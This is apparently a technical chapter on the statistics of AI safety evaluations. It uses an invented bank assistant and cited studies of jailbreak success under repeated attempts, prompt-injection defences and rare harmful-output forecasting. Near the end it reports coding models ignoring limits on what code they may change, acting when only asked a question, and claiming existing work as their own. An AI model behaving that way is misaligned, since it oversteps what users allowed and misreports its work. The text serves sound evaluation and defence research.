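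These corrections make real regressions harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.1, McNemar's test flags a category if five prompts are newly broken and none are fixed. With the Bonferroni correction, it takes eight. Seven new failures in a category of about 40 prompts would be a serious regression, but the bank's corrected test would not flag it.

The bank should therefore correct the p-values when it wants to advertise an improvement in a particular category, but not when it is looking for harm, because a missed regression could cost customers their savings, while a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. The bank can then retest each flagged category on new prompts. If nothing has changed, only about a tenth of the false alarms will recur, which is an average of 0.12 false alarms.

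The same problem arises when a team compares more than two versions. Testing the bank's filter and fraud warning separately and together gives four versions and six pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. With a threshold of 0.05 for each pair, at least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. He recommends first running one test of whether any versions differ, and comparing pairs only if that test is significant.

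He also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards.

Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. He had only the total scores, so he couldn't run paired tests, which would probably have been more sensitive. Some of the three gaps could therefore be real.

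### How many prompts to run

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, Miller's formula for the number of independent prompts becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of the paired differences, and δ is the smallest difference the bank wants to detect. For the bank, v is 0.0784 and δ is 0.04, so it needs about 385 prompts. If it used separate prompts for each version, it would need about 880 per version. The bank has to estimate v before the real test, which it can do from earlier evaluations or a small trial.

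Smaller differences take many more prompts to detect. A 2-point drop takes about four times as many as a 4-point drop. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000.

Detecting a change in rare failures takes far more conversations. Suppose 0.05% of replies in ordinary use break a policy, which is close to OpenAI's estimate for harassment by GPT-5.4 Thinking. To detect a rise to 0.07% with 80% power, a developer would need about 235,000 separate conversations for each version. A rise that small could still affect many people on a popular service.

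### The choice of grader

Testing more prompts can't remove uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. In this test and one on political ideology, standard errors that allowed for the choice of grader and other such choices were about two to three times as large as those that didn't.

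Using more data can make simple intervals less reliable. Messing also used language models to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. With one grader and one wording of its instructions, 95% intervals were reasonably accurate for 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average result across all the graders and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them but left them centred on one grader's verdicts.

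Messing's figures probably overstate the problem for a before-and-after test, because a grader's strictness mostly cancels out when it applies equally to both versions. But his method doesn't measure whether a grader is more lenient with one version than the other.

The bank can check for such leniency by having two other models grade the 1,000 saved replies to its harmful prompts and calculating the paired difference for each grader. If all three show a drop of about 4 points, the result doesn't depend much on which grader the bank chose. If one shows no drop, the fraud team should read the replies on which the graders disagree before anyone relies on the p-value of 0.002.

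## Reading histograms of scores

The paired test that gave a p-value of 0.002 counted each reply only as a pass or a failure. But the invented bank's grader scored every reply to a harmful prompt from 0 to 7. A histogram of these scores has one bar for each score, and the bar's height is the number of replies that got it.

| Invented counts by severity score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
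| Baseline run | 300 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Candidate run | 380 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 18 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The mean score fell from 1.04 to 0.67 and failures fell from 60 to 40, but the number of replies that scored 6 or 7 rose from 5 to 12.

The number of zeros rose by 80, but the filter stopped only 20 harmful drafts. Most of the other 60 probably came from drafts that would have scored 1 to 3, which the filter replaced with a stock message. The bank would have counted those drafts as passes anyway, yet the drop in 1s, 2s and 3s accounts for about 60% of the fall in the mean.

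### Drawing two comparable histograms

Two histograms are easiest to compare when they have the same bins, the same vertical axis and the same number of cases. Bins can differ by accident. Microsoft's text moderation model, for example, can return scores on the full scale from 0 to 7 or on a trimmed one with only 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the bank used the trimmed scale for one run and rounded each odd score down, the baseline's mean would drop from 1.04 to 0.82 without any change in the replies.

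If the runs have different numbers of replies, the bars should show each score's share of replies. The chart should still state the counts, because readers may not realize that 1% of a 500-reply run is five replies.

Readers also need to know the denominator of each share. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared OpenAI models trained to refuse harmful requests with models trained to give as much help as the safety policy allows. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, a refusal-trained model, were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. A model could lower this percentage just by making more mild mistakes, but that doesn't explain the result here, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses overall. For their broader set of prompts, Yuan and colleagues also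 published severity as shares of all responses, which avoids the problem.

At the bank, replies scoring 6 or 7 rose from 8% to 30% of failures, but only from 1% to 2.4% of all replies. A filter that blocked only replies scoring 4 would raise the share of failures that are severe, even though the number of severe replies stayed the same.

Severe replies are also hard to see on an ordinary chart. If the bar for 380 replies is 10 centimetres tall, the bar for 5 replies is just over a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a rise from 1 to 5 looks as large as a rise from 60 to 300. This makes the small bars visible but exaggerates changes of a few replies and can't show a count of zero. A second panel that enlarges scores 4 to 7, with the counts printed above the bars, is probably clearer for most readers.

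### What the severe scores support

The rise from 5 to 12 could be due to chance. How likely that is depends on how many prompts got severe replies in both runs, which the histograms don't show. If none did, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14. If all five prompts that got severe replies in the baseline run got them again, the p-value is 0.016.

The filter doesn't write replies, so the extra severe ones came from chance or from a change to the assistant or the grader. A new system prompt or safety training could directly cause such a rise, so a team testing either one should take the rise more seriously as a possible side effect.

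Whatever the cause, the filter let all 12 replies through, and people at the bank should read them. The grader may have been wrong about some. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) compared language-model graders with human annotators on 1,250 responses, each labelled separately for four kinds of harm. When a GPT-5 grader marked a response as harmful in one category, the annotators agreed only 23% of the time, largely because most responses were safe.

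In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents that handle email, calendars and files. He graded what the agents did on a scale from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text, lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes that reached L5 or L6 rose from 1 to 3 out of 50. These counts are too small to support his conclusion that the attacks the defence failed to stop became more dangerous, because McNemar's test on 1 and 3 episodes can't give a p-value below 0.5. He does caution that his estimates for the top of the scale rest on few episodes.

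### Seeing every threshold at once

The next table shows how many replies would fail at each possible threshold, not just the bank's threshold of 4.

| Invented counts at or above each score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline run | 200 | 140 | 90 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Candidate run | 120 | 80 | 55 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 5 |

With a threshold of 2, failures fall by 43%, from 140 to 80. With a threshold of 5 they fall by only 12%, and with a threshold of 6 they more than double. Evaluators use different thresholds. Microsoft counts a score of 4 or more as a failure by default, while Hu and colleagues, also at Microsoft, count a response as harmful if it scores 2 or more on the same scale.

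Plotting each row of the table as a line gives a cumulative curve. The candidate's curve is below the baseline's up to a threshold of 5 and above it from 6 onward. Readers who care most about severe fraud can check the right-hand end of the curves, even if the bank's headline result uses a threshold of 4. The bank should still judge the filter by the threshold it chose in advance.

An improvement is more convincing if it holds at several thresholds. Yuan and colleagues report human ratings of responses from o3 and GPT-5 Thinking on a four-point scale. The share rated safe or borderline safe rose from 85% with o3 to 90% with GPT-5 Thinking, so the share rated borderline unsafe or clearly unsafe fell by a third. The share rated clearly unsafe fell by half. GPT-5 Thinking therefore did better whether or not borderline unsafe responses count as failures.

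### Common shapes and how to check them

When the whole histogram moves down by about one point, the replies may be milder, or the grader may be more lenient. If the grader took one point off every baseline score above zero, the bank's failures would drop from 60 to 25, a bigger fall than the filter achieved. To rule out a change in the grader, the bank can have the current grader score the saved baseline replies again, mixed in with the candidate's.

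A histogram can also split into two groups, with many 0s, many 6s and 7s, and little in between. This can happen when a system either refuses or complies fully. Yuan and colleagues describe how o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously. The mean is misleading here, because it might be 3 when almost no replies score near 3. The bank can reword some of the prompts that scored 0 and see whether any then score 6 or 7.

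If many replies score 3, just under the failure threshold, the mitigation may have made harmful replies milder, or the developers may have adjusted it until replies just passed this particular grader. The grader may also favour 3. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that grader models have their own scoring tendencies, including a preference for 4 on the scale it used. A quick check is to lower the threshold by one and see whether the improvement remains. If it doesn't, people should read a mixture of replies scored 3 and 4, without seeing the scores, to find out whether they can tell them apart. The bank's results show no sign of this problem, since the number of 3s fell from 30 to 15.

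A longer tail, as in the bank's candidate run, could mean that a mitigation stops crude requests but misses sophisticated ones, or it could be noise. To check, the bank can rerun every prompt that got a severe reply in either run, several times on both versions. Rerunning only the 12 prompts that got severe replies from the candidate would make the candidate look better than it is. The repeats would show whether these prompts get worse replies with the filter on, but the bank needs new prompts to estimate how common severe replies are.

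A short tail isn't always reassuring, because graders may avoid extreme scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models compressed their scores towards the middle of the scale. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, his rule-based scoring placed only three episodes at L6, and all three language-model judges gave those episodes L4. A histogram of the judges' scores would have had no L6 bar. The bank could check for this by giving its grader a few replies that its fraud team considers 7s.

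### Which replies moved

Two histograms can't show which replies changed. The bank's 80 extra zeros could mean that 80 replies moved to 0 and none moved away, or that 200 moved to 0 and 120 moved away. To find out, the bank can subtract each prompt's baseline score from its candidate score and draw a histogram of these paired differences.

| Change in score (invented) | Down 4 or more | Down 1 to 3 | No change | Up 1 to 3 | Up 4 or more |
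|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 21 | 92 | 355 | 29 | 3 |

Scores fell for 113 prompts and rose for 32. Two of the three largest rises were from a 0 to a 6 or 7, so the bank should read those replies first.

Microsoft's jailbreak defect rate is a similar measure, the share of test cases in which adding a jailbreak to the prompt raises the severity score. The equivalent for the bank is 32 in 500, or 6.4%. A null run would also have some score increases, so this doesn't mean that the filter made 6.4% of replies worse.

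Some of the changes may come from the grader alone. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent score. Those ratings measured general quality, so a severity grader with clear definitions may be more consistent. Regrading a sample of replies would show how many one-point changes to expect from the grader.

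It also found that separate ratings often produce ties. An alternative is to have the grader read both replies side by side and say which is better and by how much. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that displays a histogram of such comparisons, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Its developers added the histogram because users who saw only an average score often asked about the distribution. The tool's win rates also depend on a threshold, since a model wins a comparison only if its average score is above 0.3. A safety team would need to ask the grader which reply is less harmful, because a grader asked which is better might choose the more helpful one.

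A paired difference doesn't show the starting score. A fall from 7 to 6 and a fall from 4 to 3 both count as −1, but only the second turns a failure into a pass. A transition table shows both scores. Hu and colleagues used one to compare the severity of each prompt with the severity of the response, after merging the eight scores into four levels. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. The same kind of table can compare scores before and after a mitigation.

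| Invented results: baseline score | Candidate 0–1 | Candidate 2–3 | Candidate 4–5 | Candidate 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 352 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2–3 | 46 | 27 | 7 | 0 |
| 4–5 | 21 | 8 | 19 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Three prompts got severe replies both with and without the filter, nine only with it, and two only without it. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for this split. Seven of the nine had already failed without the filter, with scores of 4 or 5, so their higher scores did not change the failure rate.

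If the true increase is as large as the measured one, the bank would need about 870 harmful prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it. The bank could test the filter alone more easily by passing the baseline's saved drafts through it. The number of severe replies could not rise above five, and the bank would learn how many of the five the filter stops.

### Measures of the tail

Several measures summarize a histogram in one number while giving more weight to its severe end than the mean does. One such measure is a quantile, the score that a given share of replies don't exceed. The 90th percentile of the bank's scores fell from 4 to 3, the 95th stayed at 4, and the 99th rose from 5 to 6. With only eight possible scores, quantiles move in whole steps. Changing a single 4 to a 5 in the baseline run would have raised its 95th percentile from 4 to 5.

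The tail average is the mean score of the worst replies, such as the worst 5%. Finance researchers call it conditional value at risk. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the mean, a quantile and the tail average as different ways of weighting the quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, a single quantile puts all the weight at one point, and the tail average equally weights only the quantiles above a chosen point.

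The worst 5% of the bank's 500 replies are 25 replies:

baseline: (1 × 7 + 4 × 6 + 20 × 5) / 25 = 5.24

candidate: (5 × 7 + 7 × 6 + 10 × 5 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 5.56

This suggests that the worst replies got worse, but the paired 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.9. The result also depends on the choice of 5%. The average for the worst 10% fell slightly, from 4.62 to 4.58, so the bank should also fix this percentage in advance.

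*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts using the worst 5% of scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher tail average (3.78 against 3.50). These two models are the only pair that changes order when ranked by the tail instead of the mean. The main results don't support the paper's claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, since no two models with close averages differ by nearly that much. Some neighbouring models also have overlapping confidence intervals. Still, a mitigation may affect mild and severe replies differently, so the mean and the tail could lead to different conclusions more often in before-and-after tests than in comparisons between models.

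Tail measures need a lot of data. Zhou (2026) studied the tail index, which describes how quickly scores become rarer as severity rises, in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Zhou compared a model with a copy of itself that had noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts per version, which put 100 replies in each tail, the index differed by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou had decided to treat as meaningful. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A simple count is easier to estimate than the tail index, but the bank has only 12 severe replies.

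Zhou also found that scores with a fixed maximum can distort the tail. The toxicity scores he used couldn't go above 1, and one model's worst responses piled up near that limit. He corrected this by stretching the top of the scale, but the bank can't do the same with whole-number grades. A 7 may cover both a usable scam script and a much more dangerous one, so a change from one to the other wouldn't affect the tail average.

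### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. For the bank, the distance is 0.16, because the largest gap is at a threshold of 1, which 40% of baseline replies and 24% of candidate replies reach. At a threshold of 6 the gap is only 0.014, so the extra severe replies don't affect the result. A large distance shows that the scores changed, but not whether they improved.

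Stochastic dominance accounts for the direction of the change. One version dominates the other if, at every threshold, no more of its replies score that high or higher, and at one or more thresholds, fewer do. Anyone who agrees that higher scores are worse should then prefer that version, however much worse they consider a 7 than a 4. The bank's filtered version doesn't dominate, because more of its replies reach 6 and 7, and the unfiltered version doesn't dominate either.

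A few replies can be enough to make the curves cross, so the bank also needs a statistical test for dominance. In *Betting on Bets*, Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) developed tests that remain valid when researchers check the results continuously. They suggest these tests for scores that have an order but no fixed spacing, and for distributions with similar means. These tests would suit a bank that adds prompts in batches and stops once the evidence is clear, because checking an ordinary p-value after every batch would raise the chance of a false alarm.

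Tests designed for continuous measurements can mislead on an eight-point scale. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes that ties are practically impossible, but most of the bank's replies have the same score. Ties make its p-values too high, so it can miss real changes. It also ignores the pairing between the two runs.

Microsoft uses t-tests to compare runs in Foundry. A t-test of mean severity gives every one-point step equal weight. On Microsoft's scale for hateful content, a 4 or 5 can be an insult or a slur, while a 6 or 7 includes planning hate crimes, so moving from 5 to 6 may be worse than moving from 1 to 2.

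For scores of this kind, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) suggests the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It drops the prompts whose scores didn't change, ranks the others by the size of the change, and compares the total rank of the falls with that of the rises. For the bank, the p-value is far below 0.001. But the test still treats a fall from 2 to 0 as bigger than a rise from 6 to 7, and the many small falls outweigh the few severe rises.

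The sign-flipping test in Chandrahas's library avoids the problems with ties and pairing. The bank can extend it from the average to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the tail average or the number of 6s and 7s by randomly swapping the two versions' scores within each prompt. But no test can make up for having few severe replies.

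## Finding failures that the average hides

The hypothetical bank tried each harmful prompt only once per run, so it can't tell from the results whether a prompt always gets a safe reply or got one by luck. A fraudster who keeps retrying a prompt that was safe only by luck will eventually get an unsafe reply.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a prompt produces a harmful reply with probability p each time someone sends it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of K safe replies in a row is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one harmful reply is therefore:

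1 − (1 − p)^K

We can compare two more invented assistants on 100 harmful prompts. One, the leaky assistant, fails 2% of the time on every prompt. The other, the patchy assistant, fails 20% of the time on 10 of the prompts and never fails on the other 90. Averaged over all 100 prompts, both fail 2% of the time.

| Invented share of prompts with at least one failure | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
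|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky assistant | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| Patchy assistant | 2% | 7% | 10% |

After 50 attempts per prompt, the leaky assistant has failed at least once on 64% of the prompts (1 − 0.98^50). The patchy assistant has almost certainly failed on all 10 of its weak prompts (1 − 0.8^50 is nearly 1) and on no others.

The two assistants are equally dangerous for a customer who gets a bad reply by accident. The leaky assistant is worse if fraudsters want many different things and can retry, because they can eventually get almost anything. The patchy assistant is worse if a fraudster wants something covered by the 10 weak prompts, because he needs about 5 attempts on average instead of 50, which gives the bank less time to notice him. But it is easier to repair, because the bank can find the 10 prompts and work on them.

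For a given average failure rate, the share of prompts that fail at least once over repeated attempts is highest when every prompt is equally risky. A mitigation that makes the worst prompts safer and the safest ones slightly riskier could therefore help persistent attackers without changing the single-attempt rate. Raising the temperature had this effect in the Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, where the best-of-49 rate rose while the single-response rate mostly stayed flat. These results partly contradict an earlier claim by Huang's team that some settings make a model more vulnerable even to a single attempt.

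Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The share of unsafe responses was nearly the same with 5 responses per prompt (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

Sending every prompt 150 times is expensive, so they trained a simple model to predict a prompt's risk of failure from its wording and meaning. Among the prompts that had passed all five times, the 10% with the highest predicted risk contained 25% of the failures found later. Picking the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well, at 24%. The bank could also choose prompts this way, provided it uses failures from both runs to choose them and runs the extra attempts on both versions.

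In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 varied responses per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it answered more. The ranking of a baseline and a candidate could reverse in the same way.

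Some of these failures may be grading errors, which accumulate just as real failures do. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies. The figure for Phi-4 suggests this grader did better than that, at least on Phi-4's responses. Still, when a prompt has failed only once in thousands of attempts, a person should read that reply.

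It may be possible to predict the results of many attempts from fewer. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast attack success over 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt. They assume that the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of prompts with no successful attack then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where N is the number of attempts and α is lower when more prompts have probabilities close to zero. If 60% of prompts have had no successful attack after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, that share will fall to about 24% after 1,000.

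Their forecasts were much more accurate than a simple baseline's, but a beta distribution gives no prompt a failure probability of exactly zero, so it would predict that some of the patchy assistant's 90 safe prompts eventually fail. A filter can reduce a prompt's failure probability to zero, for example by blocking every reply that contains a certain phrase. The bank should therefore estimate α separately for each version and check the forecasts by trying a few prompts 1,000 times each.

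### Worst-case scores

In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports resistance to jailbreaks as a "worst-case defender success rate". The attackers probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation. OpenAI explains that at a high attacker budget, both the model and the grader must hold up in every jailbreak scenario. This suggests that one successful attack counts as a failure for the defender, however many attacks failed before it.

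OpenAI expects the score to vary more as the budget grows. To see why, suppose a test has 100 scenarios and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success.

| Attempts per scenario | Expected defender success | Standard error | Expected success if attempts work 1.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.0 points | 98.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 4.9 points | 47% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.8 points | 0.05% |

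With 50 attempts, the defender wins some scenarios and loses others, so luck has more influence on the total. Raising the success rate of each attempt from 1% to 1.5% also lowers the defender's score by about 14 points, compared with half a point when there is only one attempt. The higher success rate could come entirely from the grader wrongly flagging harmless replies.

At 500 attempts the score hardly varies, because the defender loses almost every scenario. Such a test couldn't detect a mitigation that made each attack a third less likely to work. The bank should report the score at several attempt budgets, including one at which both versions win and lose a fair number of scenarios.

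### No failures in 500 cases

Suppose a stricter filter leaves no failures at all in the bank's 500 harmful prompts. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, the bank can look for the p that gives a 5% chance of 500 safe replies:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that with any higher failure rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is lower than the 0.8% at the top of the Wilson interval mostly because that interval allows for errors in both directions. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so the bank would need about 30,000 cases without a failure to bring it down to one in 10,000.

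Related prompts weaken this bound too. With 50 scenarios in ten wordings each, the bound could be as high as about 6%. Sending one prompt 500 times gives a bound for that prompt only.

An unfiltered assistant with a true failure rate of 0.4% would have no failures on 500 prompts about 13% of the time. So if the baseline run had 2 failures and the candidate run had none, the bank would have little evidence that the filter helped.

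### Forecasting rare failures

A pass or fail result gives little information about how close a system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that each prompt produces a harmful response. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts.

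They convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

On this scale, the highest scores tend to rise by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest test scores and extend that line.

For example, suppose one in 100 of the bank's prompts has at least a 0.1% (10^−3) chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% (10^−2) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. If the line continues, it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase, so one prompt in 10,000 would have at least a 10^−1.33 chance, or about 5%, and one in 100,000 would have at least a 13% chance. The bank would have forecast a fairly reliable way to misuse its assistant, even though no prompt in its test worked more than occasionally.

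Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would elicit the information more than half the time.

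The method depends on two assumptions, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines in detail. The line must stay straight far beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures in use. The forecast can be too high or too low if the line bends, and it will tend to be too low if the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. In one of the paper's experiments, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

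They also tried the method on toxic prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, whereas Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only about a third of cases. The test covers a narrow kind of failure, but the result matters because underestimates are the dangerous errors.

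A mitigation can make this problem worse. If the bank's filter blocks every familiar kind of scam but misses a rare one, the highest scores in a small test will fall, and so will the forecast, even though the true worst case may not have changed. Before trusting a lower forecast, the bank should have its fraud team add unusual kinds of request to both runs.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the forecast line. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze and about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so testers should also use measurements that were not used in the training.

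The forecast also needs accurate probabilities for individual prompts, which can take thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and Q(x) is the altered model's. A harmful response that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original is counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 responses, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the bank couldn't use it on a model it rents from a supplier.

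Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to how a model will respond to similar prompts. Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance on the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case well on prompts they had set aside, but they split these rewordings at random, so both halves probably contained versions of the same requests. Forecasting the worst case for a new kind of scam would be a harder test.

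Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages, without access to the model's weights. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations of them, and repeat. If 10% of prompts reach one level, and 10% of those reach the next, the method estimates that 1% of all prompts reach the higher level. They tested it only on extremely long or repetitive responses. The estimates changed substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they caution that these aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. To compare two versions of a model, testers would have to generate prompts the same way for both.

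### Results by group

An average over many kinds of request can also hide a failure that is common in one of them. Even when both runs use the same prompts, and so the same mix of requests, an improvement in a large category can outweigh a decline in a small one. Suppose the bank breaks down by category its results for the fraud warning it tried in the system prompt, without the filter.

| Invented failures by category | Prompts | No warning | Warning |
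|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and email scams | 300 | 45 | 24 |
| Card fraud | 120 | 10 | 8 |
| Money laundering | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Taking money from a vulnerable relative | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 500 | 60 | 45 |

Total failures fell by a quarter, but the failure rate for the last category rose from 7% to 33%. Perhaps the warning included an instruction to help customers protect their relatives from scammers, and the assistant now explains how to take over a parent's account to anyone who claims to be protecting that parent. If the 2 original failures recurred, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008 for the 8 new ones, which is low enough to remain significant after correcting for testing four categories.

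OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a breakdown in which some scores rose and others fell. The scores below are from deliberately difficult prompts and show the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Violence | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 |
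| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 |

OpenAI describes the two models as on par and says that for most categories the regressions are not statistically significant. But the violation rate for sexual content involving minors rose from 3.4% to 5.9%, and a gain on harassment doesn't make up for that. The extremism score of 0.925 could mean 3 failures in 40 prompts, which might be chance, or 30 in 400, which almost certainly isn't. Developers should report the number of prompts next to each score.

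OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content in use at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5. But it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of conversation turns, and that harmful mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes at a threshold of 0.1, and OpenAI didn't correct for testing several categories, so either could be due to chance.

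An average can hide a large gain too. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain would raise an average of twelve equally weighted categories by less than 3 points. It would also be useful to know whether the remaining 8.5% comes from many jailbreaks that occasionally work or a few that nearly always do, because criminals can share the reliable ones.

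The bank can divide the results by language as well as by harm category. It should translate the same requests into each language, so that a difference can't come from the requests. Suppose 6 of the assistant's 60 harmful drafts are in Polish, and the filter stops none of them, although it stops a third of harmful drafts overall. If it worked equally well in Polish, it would still miss all six about 9% of the time, so the bank should test more Polish prompts before concluding that the filter fails in that language.

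Long conversations give an assistant more chances to fail. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, by the same formula as for repeated attempts. A filter that reads one reply at a time may also miss a scam script that the assistant spreads over several replies. The bank should report results separately for short and long conversations.

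Over-refusal can fall mainly on one group of users. Suppose 50 of the bank's 500 harmless prompts come from customers who manage a relative's account, and these prompts account for 9 of the filter's 17 new refusals. The filter would newly refuse 18% of these customers' requests but fewer than 2% of everyone else's. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI singles out users under 18, for whom it says the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently. It also singles out high-severity scenarios in which the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request.

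Testers can't check every combination of groups. Four harm categories, three languages, three conversation lengths and two user groups make 72 combinations, or about 7 of the bank's harmful prompts in each. The bank should choose a few important groups in advance and use any others only to suggest what to test next.

Some groups of failures can be identified only after the runs. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on coding tasks, its monitor flagged slightly more misaligned behaviour in several categories, nearly all of it mild. OpenAI then sorted the flagged cases by the user's situation and what the model did wrong. It found significant increases in specific habits, such as treating existing work as the model's own, ignoring limits on what code it could change, and taking action when the user had only asked a question. A developer can train against these habits much more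 easily than against a slightly higher average.

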